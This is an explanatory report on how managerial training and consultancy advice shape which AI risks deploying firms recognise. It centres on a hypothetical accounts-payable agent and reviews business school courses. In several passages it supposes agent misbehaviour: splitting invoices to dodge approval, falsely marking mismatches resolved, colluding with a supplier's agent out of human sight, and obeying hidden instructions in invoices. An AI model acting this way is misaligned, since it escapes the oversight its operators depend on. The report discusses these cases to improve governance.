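# How managerial training shapes what deploying firms treat as AI risk

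## What counts as AI risk and how managers learn it

In business, AI risk means the harm that an AI system may do to a company, to the people it deals with or to the public. Most companies that face this risk bought the system or found it inside software they already had, and their managers learned what might go wrong from business schools, consultancies, professional certifications and legally required training. The share of American companies with at least 250 staff that use AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% seven months later, according to US Census Bureau figures cited in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). One criticism of the training is that it presents AI risk as a matter of bias, privacy and intellectual property and leaves out loss of control. Whether that criticism is fair depends a good deal on what those terms cover.

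### One purchased system, three risk registers

Suppose a wholesaler installs an AI agent in accounts payable, the office that pays its bills. An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as sending messages or changing records, as well as return text. This one reads emailed invoices, matches each to a purchase order and a delivery note, corrects supplier records and sends payments. A clerk approves payments above £5,000. Before the agent goes live, the finance director asks a privacy lawyer, a security officer and an AI safety researcher to fill in the risk register, a table of what might go wrong, how likely and how bad each problem would be, and who must deal with it.

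The privacy lawyer starts with the invoices, which contain home addresses and personal bank details because many of the suppliers are sole traders. The vendor might store the invoices abroad or train its next model on them, and the contract does not specify who must tell the suppliers about a leak. The lawyer adds that when the agent flags a sole trader as a suspected fraudster, it has in effect made a decision about a person, who may have a right to challenge it.

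The security officer thinks about how criminals could exploit the agent. Someone could send an invoice with hidden instructions to replace a supplier's bank details, which a clerk would never see but the agent would read. The agent's login can edit every supplier record, far more access than it needs, and anyone who breaks into the vendor's systems may get that login.

The AI safety researcher's entries cover risks that can arise without a criminal. The vendor tuned the agent to clear invoices quickly, so it might split a £9,000 bill into two of £4,500 so that neither has to wait for the clerk's approval. It might also mark mismatched delivery notes as resolved. A clerk who has approved three hundred correct payments in a row will probably stop reading them. Some suppliers run their own billing agents, and two agents could agree overnight on revised invoices that nobody at either company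 has seen. The researcher also wants to know how long it would take anyone to notice a problem, whether the clerk could halt the agent halfway through a payment run, and which payments the bank would return.

These registers overlap more than one would expect from the job titles. A daily cap on what the agent may pay limits the damage from both hidden instructions and split invoices, which auditors already look for because human employees split them too. A company can therefore have some of the right defences against loss of control without listing it as a risk, so the risks its managers can name are imperfect evidence of the precautions it takes. Other precautions are less likely to occur to someone working from the lawyer's or the security officer's list. Few people would think to rehearse an emergency stop, or to repeat the acceptance tests each time the vendor changes the underlying model,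 unless they had first considered that the agent itself might misbehave.

### The basic terms

The wholesaler is a deployer, or deploying firm, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its own operations, products or services, whoever built it. The vendor is a developer, an organisation that builds or trains an AI system. Many companies are both. Saeri and colleagues classed 96 of the world's 100 largest listed companies as deployers and 13 as developers of general-purpose AI. As an example of deployment, they describe a vision model that a hospital uses to diagnose skin cancer and a retailer uses to process returned stock. The hospital may harm patients if the model is less accurate on darker skin, and the retailer may lose money to fraudsters who exploit weaknesses in its image detection. Both control how they use the model, though neither trained it. Similarly, the wholesaler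 cannot retrain its agent but can decide what the agent may access and who monitors it.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues ends that conflict with those of its designers or users. The system doesn't have to be malicious or conscious. If an agent that processes invoices misreads a 1 as a 7, it has made an ordinary error. But splitting bills because split bills clear faster would be a minor case of misalignment, since the agent would be pursuing cleared invoices when the company wanted correct payments.

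Loss of control has two senses that are often confused. In the severe sense, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people have no clear way to regain it. Within a firm, loss of control means that an AI agent exceeds its authority or acts in ways its operators cannot promptly detect, stop or reverse. A wholesaler could lose control of an agent that makes its payments next month, for example, and recover after some calls to its bank and a bad quarter. Misalignment can contribute to either kind, but a firm can also lose control of an agent without it, for instance when the agent faithfully carries out a badly worded instruction with permissions that are too broad. A manager may reasonably worry about loss of control within the firm and regard the severe scenario as remote or as somebody else's job, so evidence that a course covers one does not show that it covers the other.

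Companies use the term responsible AI for practices meant to make AI fair, private, secure, explainable and accountable. This usual list does not include control by name, although security and accountability can be interpreted broadly enough to cover a fair amount of it. AI governance is the set of roles, policies and checks by which an organisation decides which uses of AI to allow and who answers for them.

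### A common yardstick

A syllabus, a consultancy's survey and an annual report rarely use the same words for the same risk, so comparing them requires a single risk taxonomy, meaning a fixed list of risk categories. The MIT AI Risk Repository is the most convenient one. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues built it from existing classifications of AI risk (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). It now lists more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* One part of the repository sorts these risks by cause (how, when and why each arises), and another, which this section uses, sorts them by subject into seven domains and 24 categories. The right-hand column below applies each domain to the wholesaler.

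| Domain | Categories | In accounts payable |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance | The agent flags suppliers with foreign names as fraudulent more often |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; AI security vulnerabilities | Bank details leak; hidden text redirects a payment |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of consensus reality | The agent gives a supplier a wrong payment date |
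| Malicious actors | Disinformation and influence; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams | A criminal uses AI to forge a supplier's invoices |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | The clerk stops reading what the agent proposes |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human creativity; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | The company dismisses half its clerks |
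| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI misalignment; dangerous capabilities; capability and robustness; transparency and interpretability; AI welfare; multi-agent risks | The agent splits invoices to avoid approval |

No category goes by the name of loss of control. Four of them bear on it:

- AI misalignment covers systems that act against the goals or values of people, especially their designers and users. It includes reward hacking, in which a system scores well by a route its designers did not intend.
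- Dangerous capabilities are abilities such as deception, cyber-offence and self-proliferation (a system spreading copies of itself) that raise the potential for mass harm, whether through a malicious person, a misaligned system or a plain malfunction.
- Loss of human agency covers people handing key decisions to AI, and AI decisions that wear away human control and autonomy.
- Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact. They may collude or come into conflict, or one failure may set off others.

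The four categories only roughly match the problems firms can have controlling their agents. Dangerous capabilities includes misuse by people who fully control their systems, and loss of human agency includes people becoming mentally dependent on machines, which is a different problem from a runaway payment agent. Many of the control problems that can arise inside a firm also fall under other categories. An agent that overpays because it cannot read a smudged total falls under capability and robustness, hidden text in an invoice under AI security vulnerabilities, and the inattentive clerk under overreliance. Counting only the four categories will therefore understate how much attention deploying firms give to controlling their agents, though the count should be more accurate for severe loss of control.

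The familiar concerns of bias, privacy and intellectual property also don't exactly match the repository's categories. Bias corresponds to discrimination and unequal performance, and privacy to loss of privacy. Intellectual property has no category of its own. The repository puts leaks of confidential material under loss of privacy, and AI's reproduction of creative work under devaluation of human creativity. Inaccuracy, which executives often worry about, falls under capability and robustness if one looks at the failure, or under false information if one looks at the person it misleads.

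Saeri and colleagues used the 24 categories to code the public documents of 200 large companies for risk acknowledgements. A risk acknowledgement is a company's public statement that a given AI risk exists or is relevant, whether or not the company describes a response. This standard is easy to meet, and it measures risk management only indirectly, since a company can manage a risk without publishing anything about it or acknowledge one it does nothing to manage.

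### From a syllabus to a budget

Several things have to happen before training affects what the wholesaler does. First, somebody has to divide the subject into topics. A business school does this when it allocates its limited class hours, a certification body when it publishes a body of knowledge (the official list of what its examination covers), and a consultancy when it publishes or sells a maturity model (a scale that scores how developed an organisation's practices are). The syllabus, the body of knowledge and the maturity model each contain a risk taxonomy, whether or not their makers call it one. Topics are easier to teach when they come with a statute, a few well-known cases and a recognised kind of expert, as privacy and discrimination do.

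Graduates, newly certified staff and advisers then carry these categories of risk into companies. Advisers can reach even a firm that has never hired an MBA. A wholesaler, for example, may first see a list of AI risks in a questionnaire from its auditor.

Inside a firm, the categories become options on forms. A risk register template has a menu of risk types, and a survey asks executives to pick their main concerns from a list. An executive who ticks "privacy" has chosen among options that somebody else wrote. If the consultancy that wrote the list publishes the results and lecturers put them on next year's slides, the results start to serve as evidence for the list, even though the list limited what executives could answer.

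Firms allocate money last. Each risk in the register has an owner who can ask for staff, software or an outside test, while a risk left out of it usually has no owner to make the request.

Several steps lie between a manager's training and a company's spending on AI risk, and any of them can fail. Students forget what they learned. A new graduate has little say over a risk register that the finance director signs. The security budget may be older than the company's interest in AI, in which case the company would have spent the money anyway. A manager who has watched one payment run go wrong may learn more from it than from any course. If training shaped the registers, we would expect to find the same categories in syllabuses and company registers, but finding them would not test the steps in between. Experiments that train or brief some managers and not others can test some of those steps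 directly.

### Why shared training would make firms alike

The idea that professional education spreads practices from firm to firm comes from the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell. Their 1983 article *The Iron Cage Revisited* gave three mechanisms that make organisations in the same field grow similar. The first is coercive pressure, in which governments and funders impose requirements. The second is mimetic pressure, in which organisations that are unsure what to do copy others. The third, which concerns managers' training, is normative isomorphism, in which organisations grow alike because their staff share the same professional education. Universities teach a common way of seeing problems, professional associations keep spreading it, and employers hire from the same pool, so managers who have never met choose the same solutions.

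*Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) traces the theory to something Powell saw from an office window at the Yale School of Management in 1979. Students in jeans and bright colours ran to the bathrooms and changed into white shirts and navy jackets before interviews with Bain, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group. The students were changing to suit the recruiters, so the story is evidence of employers' influence rather than the school's. Business schools may also adapt their courses to suit employers, and teach the AI risks that employers already care about.

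Another of DiMaggio and Powell's cases shows how hard it is to separate the mechanisms. The New York public television station WNET lost government money under the Reagan administration, which put it under coercive pressure to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. At the same time, consultants advised it to reorganise its many small, autonomous departments from the top down. DiMaggio and Powell write that consulting firms like these spread a few organisational models across the country. WNET ended up looking like any other broadcaster, but the case alone doesn't show whether the budget cuts or the consultants contributed more to the change.

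Normative isomorphism explains why firms would share a list of risks, but not why the list would leave anything out, since firms can also become alike by learning the same correct lesson.

Lauren Edelman's work on employment law comes closer to explaining the content. In *Professional Construction of Law* (1992), Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger studied a legal doctrine that let American employees sue, in limited circumstances, when an employer fired them without good cause. They estimated the real danger to employers from published court cases in six states, and found that personnel and law journals described a far larger threat. Published cases leave out claims that employers quietly settled, so the true risk was probably somewhat higher than their estimate. The study also compared this risk only with what professionals wrote, and it concludes only that such writing may affect how employers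 respond. It remains the nearest precedent for the claim about AI because it measures the risk independently of the professional account. It also suggests that a profession might distort its account of risk towards threats it is equipped to handle.

In *Rivers of Law and Contested Terrain*, Edelman (2004) used the term "endogeneity of law" for the more general idea that a law's meaning takes shape inside the organisations and markets it is meant to regulate. Edelman, Sally Riggs Fuller and Iona Mara-Drita had described one way this happens in a 2001 article on the "managerialization" of law, in which managers recast legal ideas as good management practice. Writers in management journals turned the civil rights concern with race and sex into "diversity", which they extended to differences of outlook and lifestyle that civil rights law does not protect. Managers could similarly reduce a legal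 duty to keep a human in charge of an AI system to having a clerk tick a box.

Sociologists disagree about how cynically to view this sort of compliance. Edelman considers it largely symbolic. Others, including Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev, think employers mostly mean well but do not know what works. The difference matters for AI because better training could help a sincere but ill-informed firm, while a firm that mainly wants to look compliant would use it for that purpose.

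Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, offers a motive for the second kind of firm. In *The risk management of everything*, he dates the boom in risk management from 1995, when Barings bank collapsed and Shell damaged its reputation by planning to dispose of the Brent Spar oil platform at sea. Professions, insurers and governments manage risks for other people, which Power calls primary risk management, but they increasingly manage the secondary risk that they themselves will be blamed or penalised. In *Risky business*, Power concludes that if anything can threaten a reputation, an organisation has to manage everything, including what it cannot know.

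Risk management then becomes partly a display of control. With a well-kept register, the wholesaler can show an auditor or a court that it had a process, whether or not the process made the agent any safer. If Power is right, a risk gets onto the register once somebody could blame the company for it. Leaked bank details qualify easily. Loss of control within the firm should qualify once an agent's mistakes become expensive enough to embarrass someone. Barings is a human precedent, since a single trader brought it down by exceeding his authority and hiding the losses. No one would hold a wholesaler responsible for severe loss of control, so on Power's account managers would leave it off the register even if every business school taught it.

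### The common-cause explanation

A simpler explanation for why syllabuses and risk registers might match is that law, liability and customers may shape both. Data protection authorities can fine a company for mishandling personal data, so companies prepare for that risk and schools teach it. Customers send their suppliers security questionnaires, so companies budget for security and certification exams cover it. If so, managers would worry about much the same risks without the courses.

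Government and standards documents on AI give some support to the conventional list of risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate the documents in AGORA, a collection of AI laws, standards and similar texts, against the 24 risk categories. Security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency appear in the most documents. Multi-agent risks are among the five categories that appear in the fewest, and neither misalignment nor dangerous capabilities is in the top five. A company that based its list on these documents would therefore have one fairly close to the conventional list. But the number of documents that cover a risk is a poor guide to legal force. Discrimination, for example, is not in the top five, although older laws against it apply to AI without mentioning it.

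Edelman's findings make it hard to treat law and training as competing explanations. Few finance directors read statutes, so they learn what a law demands from lawyers, advisers and courses. In the case of wrongful dismissal, those intermediaries considerably exaggerated the threat. Laws that require companies to train their staff in AI are designed to work through that training.

Some comparisons can still separate the effects of law and training. If law determines which risks firms name, companies in different countries should name different risks even when their managers attended the same schools, and the lists should change when a statute changes but the syllabus does not. If training has its own effect, managers in the same country and the same kind of firm should decide differently after different courses. Discrimination and privacy are poor tests because the law and the courses encourage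 the same decisions. Loss of control within a firm is a better test, because an agent that splits invoices costs the wholesaler money even if no law or course covers the problem. If firms guard against it without being taught or required to, commercial self-interest explains more of their behaviour than either account allows.

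## What business schools teach about AI risk

Most business schools now teach something about AI, but it is much harder to find out what they teach about its risks. The available surveys mostly count modules, policies and training requirements. Information about content has to come from course descriptions, professors' accounts of their own classes and articles that schools publish for managers, all of which are partly advertising.

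### How far AI has entered degree programmes

In October 2024 AACSB, which accredits business schools worldwide, surveyed 236 deans and 429 faculty members about generative AI. AACSB's *GenAI Adoption in Business Schools* (2025) reports that 65% of the deans said their school was adding AI modules to its existing curriculum or would within a year. Only 13% required students to take any AI training, and 14% were creating full-time faculty posts for the subject or planned to. At most schools, then, people who already taught marketing or accounting were supposed to fit AI into their courses. They may have felt less urgency than their deans. BestColleges' *Business Schools Divided on AI Adoption* reports that 85% of the deans said their school encouraged faculty to put AI in the curriculum, compared with 63% of the faculty. The two groups came from different sets of schools, which may explain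 some of the gap.

AACSB defined generative AI for its respondents as technology that generates content, such as text or images, in response to prompts. An agent can also take actions, such as editing supplier records and sending payments, which this definition doesn't mention. A dean could therefore have answered every question accurately even if the school had taught nothing about agents.

Ethics comes up often in the survey results, usually in connection with cheating. About 47% of the deans said their school followed an AI policy, and 95% of those policies covered ethical use by students. Faculty members' own classroom rules dealt mostly with academic integrity, for example by requiring students to submit their prompts. Universities have good reason to worry about this, but learning to disclose chatbot use does not teach students how to supervise a payment agent.

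More recent evidence comes from a series of reports by Tawnya Means, founder of the consultancy Inspire Higher Ed, which works with AACSB and two other business education bodies. The first edition, in July 2025, covered 26 schools. The January 2026 edition covered 48 (Means, *A Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Business Education*, 2026), and the July 2026 edition covered 84 (AACSB, *A Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Business Education*, 2026). Sixty-seven of those 84 schools are in the United States and 17 are elsewhere (Ethier, *AI Adoption In B-Schools Shifts From Experiment To Institution-Wide Strategy*, 2026). AACSB accredits 74 of them (AACSB, *Report Finds Business Schools Globally Are Entering a New Era of AI*, 2026).

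Means says that the schools volunteered and that the January report is not a census. The growth from 48 to 84 therefore reflects schools joining the project at least as much as the spread of AI teaching. Columbia Business School, for example, first appears in July but may have been teaching AI long before. The reports are better evidence of what keen schools are doing, and the main change at those schools is that AI has gone from optional to compulsory. Purdue's business school requires all undergraduates to take an introduction to AI for business, the University of Washington's Foster School puts every incoming student through an AI bootcamp, and Hult International Business School has since 2024 required all its graduate students to take a course called AI and the Future of Work. The University of Colorado's Leeds School says it added AI to all fourteen of its core undergraduate courses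 within 18 months.

Means also cites AACSB's 95% figure as a sign that governance "has become standard practice". This reading seems generous, since fewer than half of the surveyed schools had a policy, and the policies apply to the schools' own students and staff.

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Undergraduate Business Programs* (Jones, Leonard and colleagues, 2026), which did not depend on volunteers, gives a less flattering picture. It reviewed undergraduate AI programmes at AACSB-accredited schools and found them far more common in computing and engineering than in business. The business programmes concentrated on creating value and on managerial decisions. This is compatible with the volunteer-based finding, because a school can put an AI session into every course without offering a degree in the subject. In that case, though, risk has to share a session or two with other AI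 topics.

### What the course descriptions mention

Means's January report recommends that AI ethics teaching cover bias and fairness, transparency and explainability, privacy, human–AI collaboration, and societal impact. The list may be influential because Means wrote the report for deans and curriculum committees. Means cites biased hiring algorithms, discriminatory lending and privacy breaches as reasons to teach the subject.

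Descriptions of teaching at eight schools mostly follow the same pattern. Means and Ethier describe five of the schools, and Georgetown McDonough describes its own MBA bootcamp. Professors describe the other two. Sanjog Misra writes about the University of Chicago's Booth School in AACSB's *Rethinking How AI Is Taught in Business Schools* (2025), and Triantis (2026) and two colleagues, Ritu Agarwal and Gordon Gao, discuss courses at Johns Hopkins's Carey Business School in *Johns Hopkins Business School professors on the MBA*. The eight schools are not a representative sample. Seven are American and the other, Hult, has campuses in several countries, so they are a poor guide to teaching in Europe or Asia.

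| School and teaching | Risks in the description | Misalignment, agent oversight or shutdown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota Carlson, Responsible AI course | Bias, fairness, transparency, privacy, security | None | Means |
| Chicago Booth, MBA teaching across subjects | Inaccuracy, bias, privacy, surveillance | None | AACSB |
| Georgetown McDonough, MBA bootcamp from autumn 2026 | Bias, privacy, governance | None | Georgetown McDonough |
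| Suffolk Sawyer, graded exercise | Sex discrimination in hiring | None, but students must catch a faulty system | Ethier |
| Washington Foster, ethics classes | The ethics of AI, corporate responsibility | Agents, with no detail on oversight | Means |
| Hult, required graduate course and marketing degree | Ethics, data ethics | None | Means |
| Iowa State Ivy, law and ethics courses | Legal and ethical implications of AI | None | Means |
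| Johns Hopkins Carey, executive MBA and agent courses | Poor performance, unpredictable behaviour | Managing agents | Triantis |

Bias and privacy recur in the eight course descriptions. Intellectual property appears in none of them, although Iowa State's business law course may well cover it. The usual criticism, that managers learn about bias, privacy and intellectual property, is therefore right about only the first two here. Neither misalignment nor shutting down a system appears in any of the descriptions.

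A description of one or two sentences leaves out most of what happens in a course. Minnesota's course covers AI security, for instance, and a lecturer could easily spend an hour on hidden instructions in invoices. The descriptions are stronger evidence of what schools think is worth advertising than of what they teach. Means advises schools to make ethics visible in their marketing because it signals their values to applicants, recruiters and donors. A school that follows this advice will presumably mention the risks those people already recognise.

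Most of this teaching treats AI as an adviser that produces an answer, a forecast or a shortlist, which students learn to question. Misra wants Booth students to ask whether an answer is accurate and complete, shows signs of bias or raises privacy concerns. Some analytics courses at William & Mary's business school require students to document how they evaluated, revised or rejected AI output, according to Katherine Guthrie, an assistant dean, in AACSB's *How AI Is Evolving in Business Schools* (2026). *A Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Business Education* (2026), a digest of the July edition from GMAC, the council that runs the GMAT entrance exam, has one line of advice on responsible AI, which is to teach students to question the options a model presents and notice what it leaves out. These are good habits, but they depend on someone reading the output before it takes effect, and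 the wholesaler's agent pays every bill under £5,000 without anyone reading its output first.

One class discussion at Booth, for example, drew on a study by the school's researchers of California's food stamp programme, where AI wrote personalised reminders to people who had not renewed their benefits. Renewals rose by 20%. Students debated whether recipients would be comfortable knowing that the database used to train the model held their personal data, and how to balance better support against more surveillance. After role-plays and short data audits, they proposed that the state collect less data, ask recipients to opt in, or first try models that need less information. The AI in this case worked as the state intended, and the objections were all about whether that use was acceptable, so students did not have to decide what to do if the system started sending people the wrong deadline.

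Suffolk's exercise comes closer to a control problem. Students earn marks for noticing that an AI hiring tool has filtered out nearly all the female applicants. The harm is conventional, but students have to spot a system doing something its operators did not ask for, and a clerk would need the same skill to notice split invoices. To control an agent, someone must also be able to stop it and undo what it did.

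### Harid's complaint about responsible AI teaching

AACSB's *AI Governance as a Leadership Discipline* (August 2026) has the most direct description of what schools focus on. Sid Ahmed El Hebri Harid writes there that they spend most of their energy on technical fluency, data literacy, prompt engineering and "the ethics of algorithmic bias". This is the impression of one practitioner, who runs a services company with several sites and is a doctoral candidate at Golden Gate University. Harid gives no count to support it, and AACSB notes that its contributors do not speak for the organization, but it fits the course descriptions fairly well.

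Harid thinks schools teach students to govern the model but neglect the organisation that produces its data. Harid sees this, rather than loss of control, as what is missing from the teaching. One proposed exercise gives students a risk dashboard for two sites. Site A has logged many small problems and Site B almost none, so the AI rates Site B as low-risk and recommends that managers pay it less attention. The instructor then reveals that supervisors at Site A encourage honest reports, while staff at Site B expect blame if they log a problem. Students have to reconsider the AI's advice, because its ratings reflect how much each site reports.

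A second exercise uses Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to lose its value once people treat it as a target. In the exercise, several sites have nearly perfect scores for punctuality and response times. Students learn that supervisors got those scores by reclassifying missed tasks as technical faults and handling complaints by phone to avoid creating a record. Students must then identify and redesign the target that caused this behavior.

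The second exercise is very close to a lesson in misalignment, although Harid emphasises that "nothing here requires the algorithm to malfunction". Relabelling missed tasks is a human version of reward hacking, and the wholesaler's agent splits bills for the same reason. Management students already learn about sales staff who game their bonuses and executives who manage earnings, so a lecturer could replace the supervisors with an AI agent and keep most of the lesson. Business schools may be more familiar with the missing material than their course descriptions suggest.

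### Teaching about severe risks and agents

Some business school material goes beyond the usual list. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, an MIT Sloan article for managers, Burnham reports on a survey in which experts put dangerous capabilities among the most severe risks. The article quotes the researcher Peter Slattery at length, including his view that many organisations still treat AI risk as a compliance issue or a distant concern. Burnham advises business leaders to ask what increasingly capable systems can now do, and whether competition is pushing their company to deploy AI faster than it can update its governance.

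This is clear evidence that business schools don't withhold information about severe AI risk from managers, but weaker evidence that they teach loss of control. Slattery's examples of dangerous capabilities are mostly things people might do with AI, such as carry out surveillance, make deepfakes or get help with biological weapons. The article also reports that the experts gave developers and governments the main responsibility for reducing the risks. A finance director could finish it much better informed and still conclude that the risks are someone else's responsibility. Reading the article is also voluntary, unlike taking a core course.

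MIT Sloan's articles on governance have a more familiar list. Stackpole, in *AI ethics and governance*, describes a talk by Jeffrey Saviano, a senior lecturer who spent three decades at the accounting firm EY. Saviano gave three examples of failure:

- A bank's developers found that a system they were testing was biased against 5% of its target customers. The directors could not agree on what to do, so the problem remained.
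- A consulting firm gave the Australian government a report containing invented material, and admitted that it had used generative AI only after the errors came to light.
- An airline's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and a court rejected the airline's defence that the chatbot was a separate actor.

All three are cases of faulty output that exposed a company to a lawsuit or bad press, which is roughly what Michael Power's account of reputational risk would predict. *The 5 forces creating urgency around ethical AI adoption*, an extract from Saviano's book published by MIT Sloan, opens with a misdiagnosed patient and a rejected job applicant, both victims of bad data. Saviano's recommendations are broader than these examples and include a board committee for AI, a decision about how much human oversight to require, and "prudent vigilance", by which Saviano means monitoring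 a system after launch and responding early when something goes wrong. A company that took this advice seriously would be better placed to catch a misbehaving agent, whatever risks the company first had in mind.

Other MIT Sloan articles deal with how much authority to give AI. *A framework for determining when AI can make decisions* presents a matrix that divides decisions between people and machines according to how ambiguous and risky they are. The wholesaler could use it to let the agent pay routine bills but leave changes to bank details to a clerk. *Balance AI innovation and risk with ‘minimum viable governance’* similarly recommends matching oversight to risk. The word "guardrails" can mislead, though, because those in the school's *4 areas where companies need AI guardrails* are there partly to prevent duplicate investments and applications that don't scale. A manager may learn mainly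 about budgets from such advice.

The Carey courses come closest in the sample to teaching about control within a firm. Triantis and his co-authors write that AI agents "lack judgment, fail in surprising ways, and act unpredictably and not always as intended". They add that pay and reputation do not motivate agents, which also currently face no legal liability, so the usual ways of controlling employees don't work on them. Their argument, which appeared in a business magazine, is more or less the AI safety researcher's case for the wholesaler's risk register.

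The exercises they describe have a different emphasis:

- In a course for executives, the head of a nonprofit built an agent to find funding opportunities. Its first reports were long and generic, and they improved once he told it about the organisation's needs and its past fundraising.
- In a finance course, students ran trading bots in a simulation. The bots treated past events as unrelated to one another and lost 4%. After the students wrote explicit rules about the order of events, the bots made 17.2%.
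- In a course on managing people and AI together, students trained an agent to judge whether patients' online reviews of doctors were favourable. One student started it on easy examples and moved on to harder ones, which cut its errors by 16%.

In all three exercises, an agent performs badly and a student improves its performance. The authors conclude that "AI agents will fail when left unmanaged", but the failure in these exercises is mediocre work. None of the exercises requires a student to notice that an agent has exceeded its authority, or to take away its access while it is running. The trading simulation would be an excellent place to practise this. An instructor could limit how much the bots may stake, leave a way around the limit, and see which students notice when a profitable bot finds it.

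The paper also mentions that Goldman Sachs barred its bankers and traders from certain AI tools and reserved them for engineers, after its leaders looked at productivity and risk. An instructor could teach this as a case about limiting who may direct an AI system, but the paper uses it to introduce the question of how to train employees to get value from AI.

At the Foster School, finance students learn to build agents that produce valuation spreadsheets in bulk, while ethics classes discuss corporate responsibility in an age of agents. If these classes aren't connected, students may learn to build agents separately from the difficult questions agents raise. Student societies don't obviously fill this gap. Means describes workshops and hands-on practice at Hult's AI society, N-AIble, but doesn't mention safety or control.

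### Why the courses take this form

What business schools teach about AI risk depends partly on who teaches it. Only 7% of the faculty members who rated themselves in AACSB's survey considered themselves experts in using generative AI for teaching, and 61% of faculty had spent 25 hours or less on AI training in the past year. Means recommends that schools invest in lecturers who know a business discipline, not in AI specialists who lack business context. That is sensible if the aim is to make AI relevant to people's jobs, but it also means that lecturers teach the risks already familiar in their discipline, such as those involving customer data in marketing or discrimination in employment law. Loss of control has no obvious department, although operations management is a plausible one because it has long dealt with faulty processes and how to stop them.

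Faculty incentives also favor business uses of AI. Ball State University's business school, for example, gives faculty financial awards for AI modules tied to such uses. Not every school relies on existing staff. The University of Wisconsin–Madison, for example, made seven appointments in machine learning, AI ethics and data analytics, though the title closest to AI risk is ethics.

The case method probably also affects which AI risks business schools teach. Schools like to teach from real events at companies, and Means advises that real cases with documented consequences work better than hypothetical ones. Court records and newspaper stories document biased hiring tools and invented citations, but a wholesaler whose AI agent overpaid suppliers for a week has little reason to let anyone write a case about it. Simulations could make up for the shortage of such cases, and some schools already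 have them. Carnegie Mellon's Tepper School has built 14 labs that simulate business situations in finance, marketing and operations, according to Ethier.

Business schools have also fitted AI risk into their existing teaching on ethics. In Means's framework, risk falls under "Responsible AI and Ethics Integration". Several schools rely on ethics centres to teach it, including Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics and Penn State's centre for business ethics. St. John's University draws on its Catholic and Vincentian mission. IMD in Switzerland scores 300 large companies on five dimensions of AI maturity, and the one closest to risk is "ethical governance". People trained in ethics tend to ask whether a company should do something and who would suffer if it did. Those are the right questions about a discriminatory hiring tool, but they are less useful for finding out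 whether a clerk can halt a payment run, which depends more on engineering and internal controls than on values.

Accreditation reinforces the general theme without dictating the topics. In its summary of the January framework, AACSB says that ethical and responsible AI use is becoming a baseline expectation, but that it is not promoting a single model. It still helps schools converge by surveying them, publishing examples of their work and co-sponsoring reports in which Means tells deans to learn from their peers rather than invent their own solutions. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's account of imitation under uncertainty. If the schools that others copy define responsible AI as bias, transparency and privacy, that definition can spread without anyone deciding to exclude other risks.

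Employers want graduates who can use AI tools. AACSB's *Closing the AI Gap in Business Education* (2026) cites a global report which found that 77% of employers expect new graduates to have experience with AI. Saif Mehkari, an economist at the University of Richmond, told AACSB that once a school hears employers want a skill, "it becomes imperative for us to teach it". But he also said that many employers "don't know what they want yet". Zhe Shan of Miami University thinks this is mainly true of smaller companies, since the top consulting firms already have AI frameworks. If so, schools that look to employers for guidance may be getting it from consultants.

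It is hard to say which of these causes matters most, but they predict different timelines. If the shortage of expertise is the main obstacle, teaching about control will arrive slowly, as schools hire and retrain. If schools mostly follow employers and published cases, it could arrive within a year or two of companies losing significant amounts of money because of their agents. The Carey courses make the second possibility more plausible, because the school offered courses on managing agents soon after companies began to use them. Those courses cover the risks people notice first, which are that agents waste time and do poor work.

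### What schools treat as normal

In late 2026, Christopher Marquis, a management professor at Cambridge, argued in the *New York Times* that the training business schools give future leaders has harmed society and that the schools should be abolished (WNYC, *Abolish Business Schools?*). Times Higher Education's *Business schools* (2026) summarises the charge as normalising the harms of the economic system. Witold Henisz, a vice dean at Wharton, replied in *Don't Abolish Business Schools. Make Them Accountable for Impact* (2026) that schools should instead prepare managers to weigh social and environmental effects alongside the value a company creates. Rhodes and Pullen (2026), in *Don't Abolish Business Schools. Radicalize Them*, warned that abolition would help populists and called for schools to become more democratic.

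The argument is mainly about profit, but it has some bearing on AI. If schools do teach managers to overlook harm to outsiders, one would expect the schools to neglect severe loss of control, because most of the harm would fall on people other than the company's shareholders. This doesn't explain neglect of loss of control within a firm. An agent that sends out wrong payments hurts the company that owns it, so even a school that cared only about profit would have a reason to teach managers how to stop it. The explanation also fits poorly with the attention schools give to bias and privacy, where the victims are usually outsiders.

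A narrower version of the complaint seems more useful. A contributor to Times Higher Education argued that every course rewards certain behaviours, whether or not the school intends it to. Suffolk gives marks for catching a system that is doing harm, while Carey's professors single out a higher return and a lower error rate as successes. By Carey's standard, a student whose agent quietly broke its instructions could still do very well if the agent made money.

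## How consultancies define AI risk for their clients

Companies that are unsure what could go wrong with AI can hire consultants to advise them. McKinsey and BCG come to the subject from strategy, and Deloitte, PwC and KPMG from accounting and audit. All five publish free lists of AI risks and charge clients for help applying them. Unlike business schools, which rely on graduates remembering what they were taught, consultants can write their firm's risk categories directly into a client's forms.

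### Six lists of risks

KPMG's *Deploying trustworthy AI* (2026), a guide for risk, compliance and legal staff, has the longest list, with 18 risks grouped under ten "pillars" such as fairness, privacy and security. Several would be familiar to any auditor, such as a system that nobody owns, a decline in performance that goes unnoticed, or an IT support team that doesn't understand how the system works. KPMG also warns that people must be able to override an AI system's decisions, though it lists this under explainability. It calls the list illustrative and expects clients to combine it with their existing controls.

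Deloitte's *Trustworthy AI—on a + note* lists six qualities that a system should have. PwC sorts risks by where they come from, such as the data, the model or a poor fit with the company's processes. Sorting by source helps a finance director decide whom to call, but it makes particular harms harder to see, because a harm such as discrimination could come from the data, the model or the way staff use the system.

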